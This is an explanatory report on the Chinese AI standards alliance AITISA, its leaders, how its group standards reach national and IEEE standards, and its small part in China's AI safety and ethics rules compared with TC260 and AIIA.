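# AITISA's place among China's AI standards and governance bodies

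## What is AITISA, and how does it differ from the bodies around it?

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA) is a Chinese alliance of universities, research institutes and companies. It writes voluntary technical standards for artificial intelligence, including one on representing and compressing neural networks, and it leads an open-source software community called OpenI. Its Chinese name, 新一代人工智能产业技术创新战略联盟, begins with "new generation" (新一代), as does the title of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council published in July 2017.

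AITISA is not a government department and cannot make binding rules. It works alongside several larger bodies that are also involved in AI standards. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), is easy to confuse with AITISA because their English names are so similar.

### The alliance and its leaders

AITISA's English name varies between sources. This report uses the form in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter of these ethical principles, and AITISA endorsed them. In the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Gao Wen* (2023), a short biography of the alliance's chairman, the name begins with "New Generation". City University of Macau's *Academician Gao Wen* uses "Strategic Alliance for Technological Innovation of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Industry". The Chinese name is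 therefore a better search term.

Gao Wen is a computer scientist who works on computer vision and video coding. The Science Forum listed him as AITISA's chairman in May 2023, and City University of Macau credits him with founding the alliance as well as heading it. Huang Tiejun, a professor of computer science at Peking University, is or was the secretary-general. The evidence is a biographical note by Ben Murphy, translation lead at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in the English translation of China's Ministry of Education's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* (2018) of an expert group on AI. Murphy wrote the note some time after the notice came out, so it does not show when Huang took the job or whether he still holds it.

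Murphy's note also places AITISA "under MOST", the Ministry of Science and Technology. Analytics India Magazine's *This Is How The Open Source Ecosystem Is Thriving And Advancing AI* makes the weaker claim that the alliance works in accordance with the ministry's regulations. AITISA's name also suggests a link, because MOST has promoted the label 产业技术创新战略联盟 ("industry technology innovation strategic alliance") since the late 2000s for research consortia of companies, universities and institutes. This evidence places AITISA within MOST's sphere, but it does not establish that the ministry founded it, funds it or appoints its leaders.

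None of these accounts gives a founding date, but AITISA was active by March 2018, when it released a licence for OpenI software, according to Analytics India Magazine. Its legal form is also unclear. The word "alliance" doesn't indicate one, because a Chinese alliance need not be a legal person. For example, the Social Organization Standardization Development Alliance, a network of Chinese associations that write standards, describes itself as an unincorporated non-profit body in its founding profile, *团体标准化发展联盟简介* (2017).

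AITISA's membership is even harder to establish. Analytics India Magazine names the early participants in OpenI, a software platform they helped to set up: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Peking University, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, the National University of Defense Technology, Beihang University, Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. Some of them may well belong to AITISA too, but the list doesn't show that any of them, including Nvidia, does.

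Besides drafting standards, AITISA has the administrative work of keeping a register of commercial users and running a patent pool under the first version of OpenI's *Open-Intelligence Open Source License*. The licence lets anyone use and redistribute the software if they keep the required notices. A commercial user must also disclose its name, contact details and purpose of use on AITISA's website. If it owns patents that cover the software, it must declare them and choose how to license them. It can offer them royalty-free, put them into AITISA's patent pool, license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms (the usual formula in standards work, which allows a fee), or refuse to license them. If the software's owner has made no choice about its own patents, the commercial user's choice applies to those too, so a firm that refuses to license its patents can expect to be refused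 the owner's.

### National, industry and group standards

China sorts its standards by who issues them. The state issues national standards, which carry the code GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are voluntary. Ministries issue industry standards for their own sectors, which are voluntary under the Standardization Law, as revised in 2017. Xinhua reported in *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025) that a new technical committee at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the first of its kind that the ministry has set up, drafts and revises industry standards for AI. Associations and alliances, including AITISA, issue group standards (团体标准), which carry the code T/ and the issuer's letters.

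The State Council first brought group standards into the national system in a reform plan of March 2015, and that June the standards authorities chose 39 national associations to pilot them. The Social Organization Standardization Development Alliance reports that the pilot associations soon found that few people outside recognised the new standards. Group standards have little legal force. A group standard binds a company only if the company adopts it, signs a contract that requires it, or falls under a regulation that refers to it. 中关村智能科技发展促进会 (2023), a Beijing association for smart technology, describes its own standards as voluntary and recommended, and forbids them to conflict with laws or mandatory national standards. The rules of 重庆市人工智能学会, the AI society of the city of Chongqing, are stricter and forbid conflict with any national or industry standard.

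An alliance that wants its work to have wider effect therefore has a reason to try to get it into a national standard, a process that goes through bodies AITISA does not control. The government also plans AI standards as a whole. MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator) and other agencies issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which cover the AI standards China should write, both for the technology itself and for its uses in particular industries.

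### The bodies around it

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes China's main AI safety and security standards. It answers to the Standardization Administration of China, and the CAC coordinates its work. TC260 drafts national standards, which the state issues, and also publishes technical documents in its own name. Unlike TC260, AITISA has no automatic access to the national standards system.

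The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a think tank subordinate to MIIT. It runs the secretariats of national committees, including TC260, and so does much of the daily work behind national standards. The appendices of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) list China's current and planned AI standards. CESI is a permanent state institute with a staff, whereas AITISA is a coalition whose leaders have their main jobs elsewhere.

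The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also belongs to MIIT. It influences AI standards through its policy research, its product testing and the alliances it organises. It leads the best known of these alliances, AIIA.

Like AITISA, AIIA brings industry and research together and cannot issue binding rules, but it has far more visible government backing. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the ministries behind AIIA in *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024). They are MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), MOST and the CAC. AIIA began with a public ceremony on 13 October 2017. Cheng's *China calls for AI alliance* (2017) reported that more than 240 companies and institutes were taking part. More than 300 people attended AIIA's 17th plenary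 meeting in Wuhan on 9 April 2026, where an MIIT official gave the keynote speech, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. The two partners are MIIT's AI committee and a committee of the China Communications Standards Association.

Unlike the other bodies, BAAI, founded in 2018, is a research laboratory, and it builds its own AI models. The Wire China's *China's AI Industry* describes it as non-profit and state-controlled. BAAI led the release of the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. The principles are a public statement of values and are not part of the system of national, industry and group standards.

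| Body | Chinese name | Who stands behind it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITISA | 新一代人工智能产业技术创新战略联盟 | Linked to MOST; leaders from Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory | Group standards; OpenI and its licences |
| TC260 | 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会 | Standardization Administration of China, with the CAC | Draft national standards; technical documents |
| CESI | 中国电子技术标准化研究院 | MIIT | White papers; secretariat work for national committees |
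| CAICT | 中国信息通信研究院 | MIIT | Policy research; product testing |
| AIIA | 中国人工智能产业发展联盟 | CAICT, with guidance from MIIT, NDRC, MOST and the CAC | Voluntary standards work; industry meetings |
| BAAI | 北京智源人工智能研究院 | State-controlled non-profit | Research; AI models |

### Telling AITISA from AIIA

The two alliances are easy to mix up. Besides having similar initials, both took shape around the State Council's 2017 plan, and large technology companies work with both. English writers also shorten and rearrange the names, so "China's AI industry alliance" could mean either.

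It could also mean other bodies. A body called CAIIIA appeared in June 2017, four months before AIIA's launch, and China Daily reported this under the headline *China forms 1st AI alliance* (2017). CAIIIA promised to incubate 50 AI products and 40 firms within three years. In April 2024, CAICT helped found a Zhongguancun Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in Beijing.

The Chinese name is the surest way to tell AITISA and AIIA apart. AITISA's name begins with 新一代 ("new generation") and contains 技术创新战略 ("technology innovation strategic"), while AIIA's begins with 中国 ("China") and has 发展 ("development") just before the word for alliance. If a text gives only the English name, the next best clue is the institutions or people it links to the alliance. CAICT, as lead institution, suggests AIIA. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun, Peng Cheng Laboratory or OpenI suggest AITISA, but they are weaker evidence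 because people and laboratories can belong to more than one alliance.

The sponsoring ministry is the weakest clue to which alliance a source means. As a rough guide, AITISA's closest contacts are with MOST and AIIA's are with MIIT, but MOST also officially backs AIIA. CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* quotes a MOST vice minister, Li Meng, promising in 2017 that the ministry "will strongly support the AIIA". A passage about an "AI industry alliance supported by MOST" could therefore refer to either alliance. A mention of MIIT is more useful, since MIIT officials regularly attend AIIA's meetings. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, chairs AIIA's strategic committee and attended its plenary in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

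### The people AITISA shares with other bodies

Readers can also mistake something Gao or Huang did in another role for an act of the alliance, because AITISA's leaders hold many posts.

Gao was the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-funded research institute, and is a professor at Peking University. He held both positions in May 2023, when the Science Forum also identified him as AITISA's chairman, and Informa's *Wen Gao*, a speaker's biography for a June 2026 conference, still lists both. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* includes him among the 27 members of that committee, which MOST announced on 15 November 2017 to advise the government on AI development. The committee is separate from MOST's expert committee on AI governance, which deals with ethics and rules, and Gao's membership doesn't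 show that he also sat on the governance committee. According to City University of Macau, he also helped draft the 2017 plan.

Huang links AITISA to BAAI. The Wire China identified him in 2025 as BAAI's former president and said Wang Zhongyuan was now in charge. Murphy's note also lists Huang as head of Peking University's computer science department. Gao and Huang both sat on the Ministry of Education's AI expert group, whose term ran from August 2018 to the end of 2020. Gao was a deputy chief of its advisory group, and Huang was a deputy chief of its working group.

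Gao and Huang worked together before AITISA in the Audio Video Coding Standards Workgroup (AVS), which writes China's standards for compressing sound and video. Gao leads AVS and Murphy lists Huang as its secretary-general, so the same two people have held the top two posts in both organisations, although Murphy places AVS under MIIT and AITISA under MOST. After long experience writing audio and video standards, they appear to have applied the same model to AI.

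OpenI is also linked to a third institution, the National University of Defense Technology, which is a military university. OSCHINA's *Yue Yu*, a conference biography, lists Yu as a researcher at the university and as director of AITISA's OpenI operation centre.

Shared personnel do not prove a formal tie between two bodies, and such overlap is close to the norm in Chinese AI policy. Of the 19 members of the Ministry of Education's advisory group, five also sat on MOST's Strategic Advisory Committee: Gao, the chairman Pan Yunhe, the computer scientists Mei Hong and Lü Jian, and Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng. Wang's membership of both groups does not make Baidu an arm of either ministry. Similarly, Huang's time at BAAI does not make AITISA a branch of BAAI, and Gao's post at Peng Cheng Laboratory does not turn the laboratory's projects into AITISA's.

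Joint work by the organisations is better evidence of a tie. Peng Cheng Laboratory helped to launch OpenI, supplies the largest share of the platform's computing power, and hosts the licence that names AITISA as manager of the software. There is less evidence for BAAI. It took part in OpenI's early stage, and AITISA endorsed the principles that BAAI released in 2019. Both are signs of cooperation, but neither gives one body authority over the other.

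## How do AITISA's standards reach CESI and the national committees?

An AITISA standard becomes a national one only if a national committee takes up the subject and produces its own text. For AI, that committee is usually TC28, the national technical committee for information technology standards, and CESI runs its secretariat. AITISA's influence depends on whether the people and institutions connected to it join the national drafting. In the best-documented case, a standard for neural networks, they headed the list of drafters.

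### From alliance draft to national standard

The usual route has five steps:

1. The alliance approves a project, experts write a draft, and the alliance publishes it as a group standard.
2. Supporters propose a national project on the same subject to the responsible committee.
3. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves the project and gives it a plan number.
4. A drafting group of companies, universities and institutes writes the national text. The committee collects outside comments and reviews the result.
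5. The SAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation issue the standard with a GB/T number.

CESI is TC28's secretariat, so it becomes involved when a proposal reaches that committee, and it can also be one of the drafters. TC28 is the Chinese counterpart of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the main international committee for information technology standards. TC28 gained an AI subcommittee, SC 42, in March 2020, according to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021).

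Companies and universities can take a subject straight to a national committee without first writing a group standard, so a national standard in AITISA's field doesn't prove that an AITISA standard came before it. A group standard also isn't guaranteed consideration as a national standard. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, in its trial rules for group standards, only encourages applications for national or industry status "when conditions are mature".

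The clearest example of the route comes from another issuer, the China Electronics Standardization Association. In 2019 it published T/CESA 1040-2019, a standard on procedures for labelling machine learning training data. By July 2021, CESI was listing a national project, number 20201611-T-469, with almost the same title.

The state can take years to issue a standard after its text is ready for final approval. AVS (2022), the audio and video coding workgroup that Gao Wen leads, lists the dates when each of its drafts passed each stage. Its standard for mobile speech and audio had a first working draft in March 2007, went out for external comment in June 2010, and was ready for final approval in June 2011, but the state did not issue it until December 2013. AVS's second-generation video standard took only nine months to pass that last stage, from March to December 2016.

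### What AITISA has published

AITISA's catalogue of standards is hard to reconstruct, partly because Chinese documents often cite a group standard by its code without naming the issuer. The table is incomplete. It lists one project that a participant credits to AITISA by name and two standards with the code T/AI, which is probably AITISA's.

| Number | Date | Subject | Evidence for AITISA |
|---|---|---|---|
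| Not known | Project approved in late 2021 | Efficient coding of graphics data, Part 2: Point cloud | Tencent Media Lab names AITISA |
| T/AI 109.2 | First issued in May 2020 | Intelligent media coding, Part 2: Video (AVS3) | T/AI code; an AVS draft |
| T/AI 110.1-2020 | 2020 | Visual privacy protection, Part 1: General technical requirements | T/AI code |

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, such as the data from a self-driving car's laser scanner. In December 2021, Tencent's multimedia research group, Tencent Media Lab, reported that AITISA had just approved a project to standardise the compression of such data. By then AVS had been working on the technology for more than two years. It began asking for input in July 2019 and issued a formal call for proposals in August 2020, with Peng Cheng Laboratory, Tencent and the drone maker DJI in the lead. AITISA's approval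 therefore formalised work already under way at AVS. AVS's online catalogue of standards lists the project as still under development and gives no national plan number, so the project hadn't reached the national stage when the catalogue was compiled.

The second entry is AVS's third-generation video format. AVS records that it became a group standard in May 2020 but does not name the issuer. The number comes from a 2022 standard by the World UHD Video Industry Alliance, which cites T/AI 109.2 under the same title. AITISA is the most likely owner of the T/AI code because it sponsored AVS's point cloud project and the two bodies have the same leaders. The inference is uncertain because AVS uses a different code, T/AVS, for its virtual reality standards.

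Whoever issued it, T/AI 109.2 came into use as a group standard, without national status. According to Tencent Media Lab, Chinese television used the format for a live 8K broadcast of the 2021 Spring Festival Gala. The World UHD Video Industry Alliance then made it one of two permitted video formats for a network of giant public screens, alongside an older format that is already a national standard. CESI and CAICT helped draft the alliance's document. CESI thus worked with a T/AI standard through a second alliance, and no national committee had to adopt the standard first.

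AVS3 also gained early recognition abroad. In July 2022 the DVB Project, which writes specifications for digital television, added it to its core specification, the first AVS format it had accepted, as Digital TV News' *DVB adds AVS3 codec to core specification* (2022) reported. The national version was further behind, and a month later AVS's progress table still had no date for its submission to national review. AVS's catalogue lists the national standard as "awaiting for promulgation", which suggests a much later stage, but the catalogue is undated and may be more recent than the table.

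### The neural network standard

The best case for studying AITISA's ties to TC28 is *GB/T 42382.1-2023*, a voluntary national standard on representing and compressing neural networks. The state issued it on 17 March 2023, and it took effect on 1 October that year.

The standard deals with a practical problem. A trained neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with a description of how the network's layers fit together. Different software tools store this information in different ways, so a model built with one tool may not run in another. The standard sets out a common description for convolutional neural networks, a type widely used to analyse images. It also covers several ways of shrinking a model:

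- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits.
- Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little.
- Structured matrices replace large tables of weights with patterned ones that take less space.

Another chapter covers encrypting model files. Developers can comply without rebuilding their software by using a separate conversion tool.

Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon had already addressed part of this problem in 2017, when they released a shared model format called ONNX. CESI noted in 2021 that Huawei supported it, as did Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Chinese developers who adopt the national standard are therefore using it instead of, or alongside, a format that many tools can already read.

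The national standard took roughly four years. Its plan number, 20192138-T-469, begins with the year 2019, and CESI still listed the project as "under study" in July 2021. TC28 proposed the standard and was responsible for it throughout. Sixteen organisations drafted it, with Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory listed first. The others included Huawei, its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, Baidu, Tencent, the camera maker Hikvision and the Beijing subsidiary of the American chip company Xilinx. CESI, which helps administer the committee, was also a drafter.

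AITISA is not on the list. The only alliance on it is the Zhongguancun Audiovisual Industry Technology Innovation Alliance, a separate body. However, the individual drafters include Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun. Huang is also the contact for companies that want to license the patents the standard may require. The patent holders, including Peking University, Huawei and Baidu, promised to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

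It is unclear whether an AITISA group standard came first. The foreword of *GB/T 42382.1-2023* mentions none. CESI's 2021 catalogue listed four T/CESA standards under machine learning but no T/AI standard on neural networks, though this is weak evidence because the catalogue may have gaps. One of the patents is slightly stronger evidence of earlier work. Its title translates roughly as "Neural Network Representation Standard Framework Structure", and its application number dates from 2018, so someone was designing a standard of this kind before the national project had a number. That could have been AITISA, AVS or a university group. So far, AITISA's link to the standard rests on its two leaders and the institutions where they work.

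### The same work at IEEE

The drafters also brought the subject to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional association that publishes international technical standards. In November 2020, IEEE (2020) announced a working group on the representation, compression, distribution and management of AI models. The group said it would draw on part of the work in the Chinese national series.

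The group's main founding members came from Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University and Baidu. The Chinese version of the announcement also names Huawei, but the English version doesn't. The chairman is Yonghong Tian, the first-named drafter of the Chinese standard (IEEE, 2022). The announcement doesn't mention AITISA, but the group admits only individuals, so we can infer little from that.

IEEE started its project after TC28 but finished first. It approved the project in September 2020 and published IEEE 2941-2021 on 18 March 2022, and the state issued the Chinese standard on 17 March 2023. The IEEE group borrowed from the Chinese project, though an engineer looking only at the publication dates could easily conclude that China had adopted an international standard.

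The two programmes have stayed close since. When the first part of the Chinese series came out, its drafters described two further parts, on large pre-trained models and on graph neural networks, which process data about connected things such as users of a social network. Less than three months later, on 5 June 2023, IEEE approved a project on large pre-trained models.

| Subject | Chinese series, GB/T 42382 | IEEE 2941 series |
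|---|---|---|
| Basic model format and compression | Part 1, for convolutional networks, issued March 2023 | 2941-2021, published March 2022 |
| Large pre-trained models | Part 2, planned in 2023: representation, compression and transfer | P2941.3: the same, plus training, instruction tuning and services |
| Graph neural networks | Part 3, planned in 2023: representation of graph data and networks, and a coding format | P2941.4: the same ground, plus a programming interface |
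| Basic AI operations | No separate part | 2941.1-2022 |
| Software that runs trained models | No separate part | 2941.2-2023 |

The IEEE projects are broader. The Chinese plan for large models mainly covers storing a model and moving it between systems, whereas IEEE's project also covers training a model and offering it as a service. IEEE has also added two standards on software interfaces, which have no equivalent in the Chinese plan. Still, the two efforts share enough people and subjects to be treated as one line of work in two places. IEEE gave Gao and Huang's circle a second, quicker way to get a standard recognized.

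### Competing routes into the system

AITISA's circle is one of several groups that supply drafts, and the government decides which subjects have priority. Five agencies, including MOST, issued the Standardization Administration of China's (SAC) *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020) to steer national projects over the following two years. CESI says it leads the resulting system. It works through a national AI standards group that the SAC set up in 2018, which includes companies, universities and research institutes. CESI does not describe a separate role for alliances, though their members could take part through the national group.

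The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the drafting of the next edition, in 2024, and MOST, the ministry closest to AITISA, was no longer among the issuers. The 2024 guidelines divide the industry into four layers: basic resources (such as computing power), development frameworks, models, and applications. A common format for neural networks would fit in the framework and model layers. AITISA's subjects are therefore still relevant, but MOST has less say over the plan.

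The China Electronics Standardization Association had a large lead among issuers of group standards by 2021. CESI gave 15 examples of AI group standards and projects that year, of which seven were the association's and one had a T/AI number. AITISA was also not among the three organisations that CESI named as quick to publish AI standards.

The same list includes a standard on robot navigation numbered T/AIIA 001-2020, but the code alone doesn't show which body issued it. "AIIA" could refer to CAICT's alliance or equally to the Shenzhen Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, one of the three organisations that CESI named.

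AIIA's main advantage is its link to MIIT's new AI standards committee. CAICT hosts the committee's secretariat and also leads AIIA, so AIIA's members can send proposals to a committee that the same institute administers. AIIA's partnership with the committee in April 2026 made the connection explicit. This route leads to industry standards, which rank below national ones, but it is short and has MIIT's backing. AITISA has no recorded arrangement of this kind with TC28.

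CAICT is also prominent in international discussions. Wei Kai, a CAICT expert, co-led the World Internet Conference's 2025 report on global AI standards. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the United Nations' telecommunications agency contributed to the report.

AITISA's own standards work in 2025 and 2026 is unclear. AVS is still active, with meetings scheduled in Dalian and Macau in the second half of 2025 and in Hangzhou and Urumqi in the first half of 2026. AITISA has sponsored AVS drafts before, so new T/AI standards may well have come out of these meetings, but the meetings are not evidence that AITISA published anything.

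## What has AITISA contributed to China's AI safety and ethics rules?

AITISA has made two known contributions to China's AI safety and ethics rules. It endorsed the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 and probably issued a group standard on visual privacy in 2020. TC260 wrote most of the later safety documents, and AIIA organised the main voluntary commitments by companies. Neither body is known to have drawn on AITISA's work.

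"Safety" has a broader meaning in these documents than in most English writing on AI. The Chinese term 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and it can also cover political content. CSET points out in *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of a draft standard on labelling data for generative AI, that the drafters counted censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

### The Beijing AI Principles

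The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* consist of 15 short statements: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Four of them bear most directly on safety and the long term:

- **Control Risks:** Developers should keep making AI systems more mature, robust, reliable and controllable, to protect data, the systems themselves and their surroundings.
- **Informed-consent:** People should understand how a system affects their rights, and should be able to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens.
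- **Harmony and Cooperation:** Countries, fields and organisations should work together to avoid a "malicious AI race".
- **Long-term Planning:** Researchers should keep studying the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

The last of these was unusually specific for a 2019 Chinese text. AIIA's draft pledge from the same spring had only a general promise to study the risks of AI development.

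Endorsing the principles committed AITISA to very little. Zeng Yi and his colleagues offered them "as an initiative" and described what people "should" do or what deserves encouragement. Endorsers took on no duty to report, and the text has no deadlines, inspections or penalties. The principle that comes closest to setting a task for a standards body is "Subdivision and Implementation", which calls for more detailed guidelines for particular uses of AI, some of which AITISA was well placed to write.

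AITISA endorsed the finished Beijing AI Principles on the day of their release, together with Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nothing indicates that it helped draft them. BAAI's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a reprint in a German data protection journal, doesn't mention AITISA, credits BAAI alone, and dates the release to 28 May instead of 25 May.

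### A standard on visual privacy

The one safety-related standard that probably belongs to AITISA is T/AI 110.1-2020, on general technical requirements for visual privacy protection. Visual privacy concerns what images and video reveal about people, such as their faces. The China Electronics Standardization Institute listed the standard as issued in July 2021 but did not describe its requirements. Its title includes "Part 1", which suggests that its drafters planned more parts.

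The group standard T/AI 110.1, whoever issued it, entered a field with few others. TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* reported that China had no official security standards for AI itself. Privacy in images was a partial exception, because TC260 was already drafting standards on facial recognition in surveillance video and on the protection of biometric information. It had also published standards on iris and fingerprint recognition. So if a later national standard on facial data resembled T/AI 110.1, TC260's own earlier work would be the more likely source, unless the drafters cited T/AI 110.1. No known rule or national standard cites it.

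There is no sign of an AITISA standard on risk assessment or ethics. The only AI risk assessment project in CESI's 2021 list of group standards belonged to the China Electronics Standardization Association. Another alliance, the China Artificial Intelligence Open Source Software Development League, had already worked on the reliability of deep learning algorithms in T/CESA 1026-2018. TC260 discussed that league, but not AITISA, in its 2019 survey of other standards organisations.

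### AIIA's pledges and commitments

AIIA has done much more on safety than AITISA, although its work is also voluntary. In 2019 it circulated a draft pledge for companies, universities and other organisations in the AI industry. Stanford University's DigiChina project published the draft in English as *Translation* (2019). Signatories would promise to assess risks throughout a system's life and ensure that people could supervise it and quickly take over. They would also carry out ethical reviews, help write standards that make principles such as privacy and transparency measurable, and accept public supervision. AIIA kept responsibility for revising and interpreting the pledge. The draft had no penalties and did not name AITISA.

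AIIA set up a safety governance committee in 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that AIIA launched its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024 and that 17 Chinese companies endorsed them, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The companies agreed to fund safety teams, test their models (including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave), protect data and infrastructure, and be more open to outside oversight. They also promised to research frontier AI safety, especially for AI agents and robots.

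Unlike the endorsers of the Beijing AI Principles, these companies faced follow-up questions. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had carried out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which data they used for safety evaluations, but it could not force them to answer. The commitments put less emphasis on defining critical levels of risk than the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

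In July 2025, CAICT and several partners, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, released the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. According to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), the framework builds on AIIA's 2024 commitments and adds sections on frontier risks and international cooperation. Yu Xiaohui, who is both the head of CAICT and AIIA's secretary-general, led the release.

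### TC260's rules and frameworks

TC260's documents have the most practical weight. In February 2024 it published TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services, with numerical tests for both training data and models:

- **Training data:** Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers:** Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
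- **Refusals:** The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should.

Companies used the document, which was not a law, for the safety assessments that the CAC expects before a public launch. A voluntary national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025. AITISA is not known to have contributed to either text.

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider range of risks and has less direct force. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, and the law firm Haynes Boone described it as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, classifies risks in more detail and includes principles for grading their severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What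 to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. They called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. It divides risks into those inside AI systems, those that arise from their use, and wider secondary effects. One of its five governance principles is about preventing loss of control, and an appendix covers AI agents. In the preface, TC260 warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and might develop faster than people could foresee or control.

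TC260 organised the work on version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, though China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed it more broadly to "the Chinese government". Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) named two of the drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre, and grouped the rest as professional institutions, research institutes and companies. AITISA could be among the unnamed bodies, but there is no evidence that it is.

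TC260 is also planning more detailed standards. In January 2025 it circulated a map of 24 current and future AI safety standards, including a proposed guide to building safeguards against loss of control, according to Concordia AI. MIIT's new AI committee published its own plans that March, covering subjects such as interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and the safety of AI agents.

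| Document | Who wrote or organised it | Force | AITISA's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Zeng Yi led the drafting; BAAI led the release | Statement of values | Endorsed it |
| T/AI 110.1, 2020 | Probably AITISA | Voluntary group standard | Probable issuer |
| Joint Pledge draft, 2019 | AIIA | Voluntary | None known |
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | AIIA, with follow-up by CAICT | Voluntary | None known; the signatories are companies |
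| TC260-003, 2024 | TC260 | Technical document, now replaced by a voluntary national standard | None known |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | TC260; version 3.0 under CAC guidance | Non-binding guidance | None known |

### Did AITISA influence these rules?

The best evidence that AITISA influenced a later rule would be that the rule cites AITISA's work or copies its text. It would be weaker evidence if the same people drafted an AITISA document and the rule, since they might have worked on the rule for another employer. Similar wording is the weakest evidence, because people writing about AI ethics everywhere use much the same vocabulary.

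The citations suggest that the rules drew on sources other than AITISA. In September 2021, a committee under MOST issued ethical norms for AI, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. According to the ministry's announcement, the norms are based on the State Council's 2017 plan and the committee's own governance principles of June 2019. The announcement does not mention the Beijing AI Principles. TC260's October 2019 white paper also omits them, although it reviews ethics codes from several countries and describes two Chinese texts from that year. The omission is striking because Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation helped write the white paper, and all three had endorsed the principles five months earlier.

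Those three institutions are also the best evidence of shared drafters. AITISA and BAAI were not among the white paper's 29 institutional authors, and Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi were not among its individual authors. The overlap was smaller still in a draft guide to the safe use of AI that TC260's secretariat circulated in January 2026. The guide lists 22 organisations as drafters, with CESI first, followed by government data centres, banks, laboratories and technology companies. AITISA, BAAI and Peking University are not on the list. It ends with "etc.", so it may be incomplete, but the separate list of individual drafters doesn't include Gao or Huang either.

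The wording shows more similarities, mostly between AIIA's 2019 pledge and the Beijing AI Principles. Both call for AI to advance "the progress of society and human civilization", pair "maturity" with "robustness", and oppose platform monopolies. DigiChina published its translation of the pledge only 23 days after the principles came out, so AIIA may have borrowed from them. The two groups may just as well have drawn on the same earlier texts, and some of the resemblance may come from translation. If AIIA did borrow, the credit would belong mainly to Zeng and BAAI, since AITISA only endorsed the principles.

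The emphasis on control in TC260's frameworks has older sources too. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in 2018 that AI must be secure, reliable and controllable, and TC260 quoted him in the preface to its white paper. Human control is also one of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California. TC260 counted those principles among the world's most influential work on AI ethics.

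A better argument for AITISA's influence rests on its chairman, Gao, who reportedly helped draft the State Council's 2017 plan. That plan called for ethical norms and for a system to supervise and assess AI security. The 2021 norms cite it as part of their basis, so Gao probably had some influence on them. A second argument rests on BAAI and Peking University, both founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association. This network presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and it hosted the release of the 2025 commitments framework. Four of the eight founding members listed by Concordia AI had released or endorsed the Beijing AI Principles in 2019.

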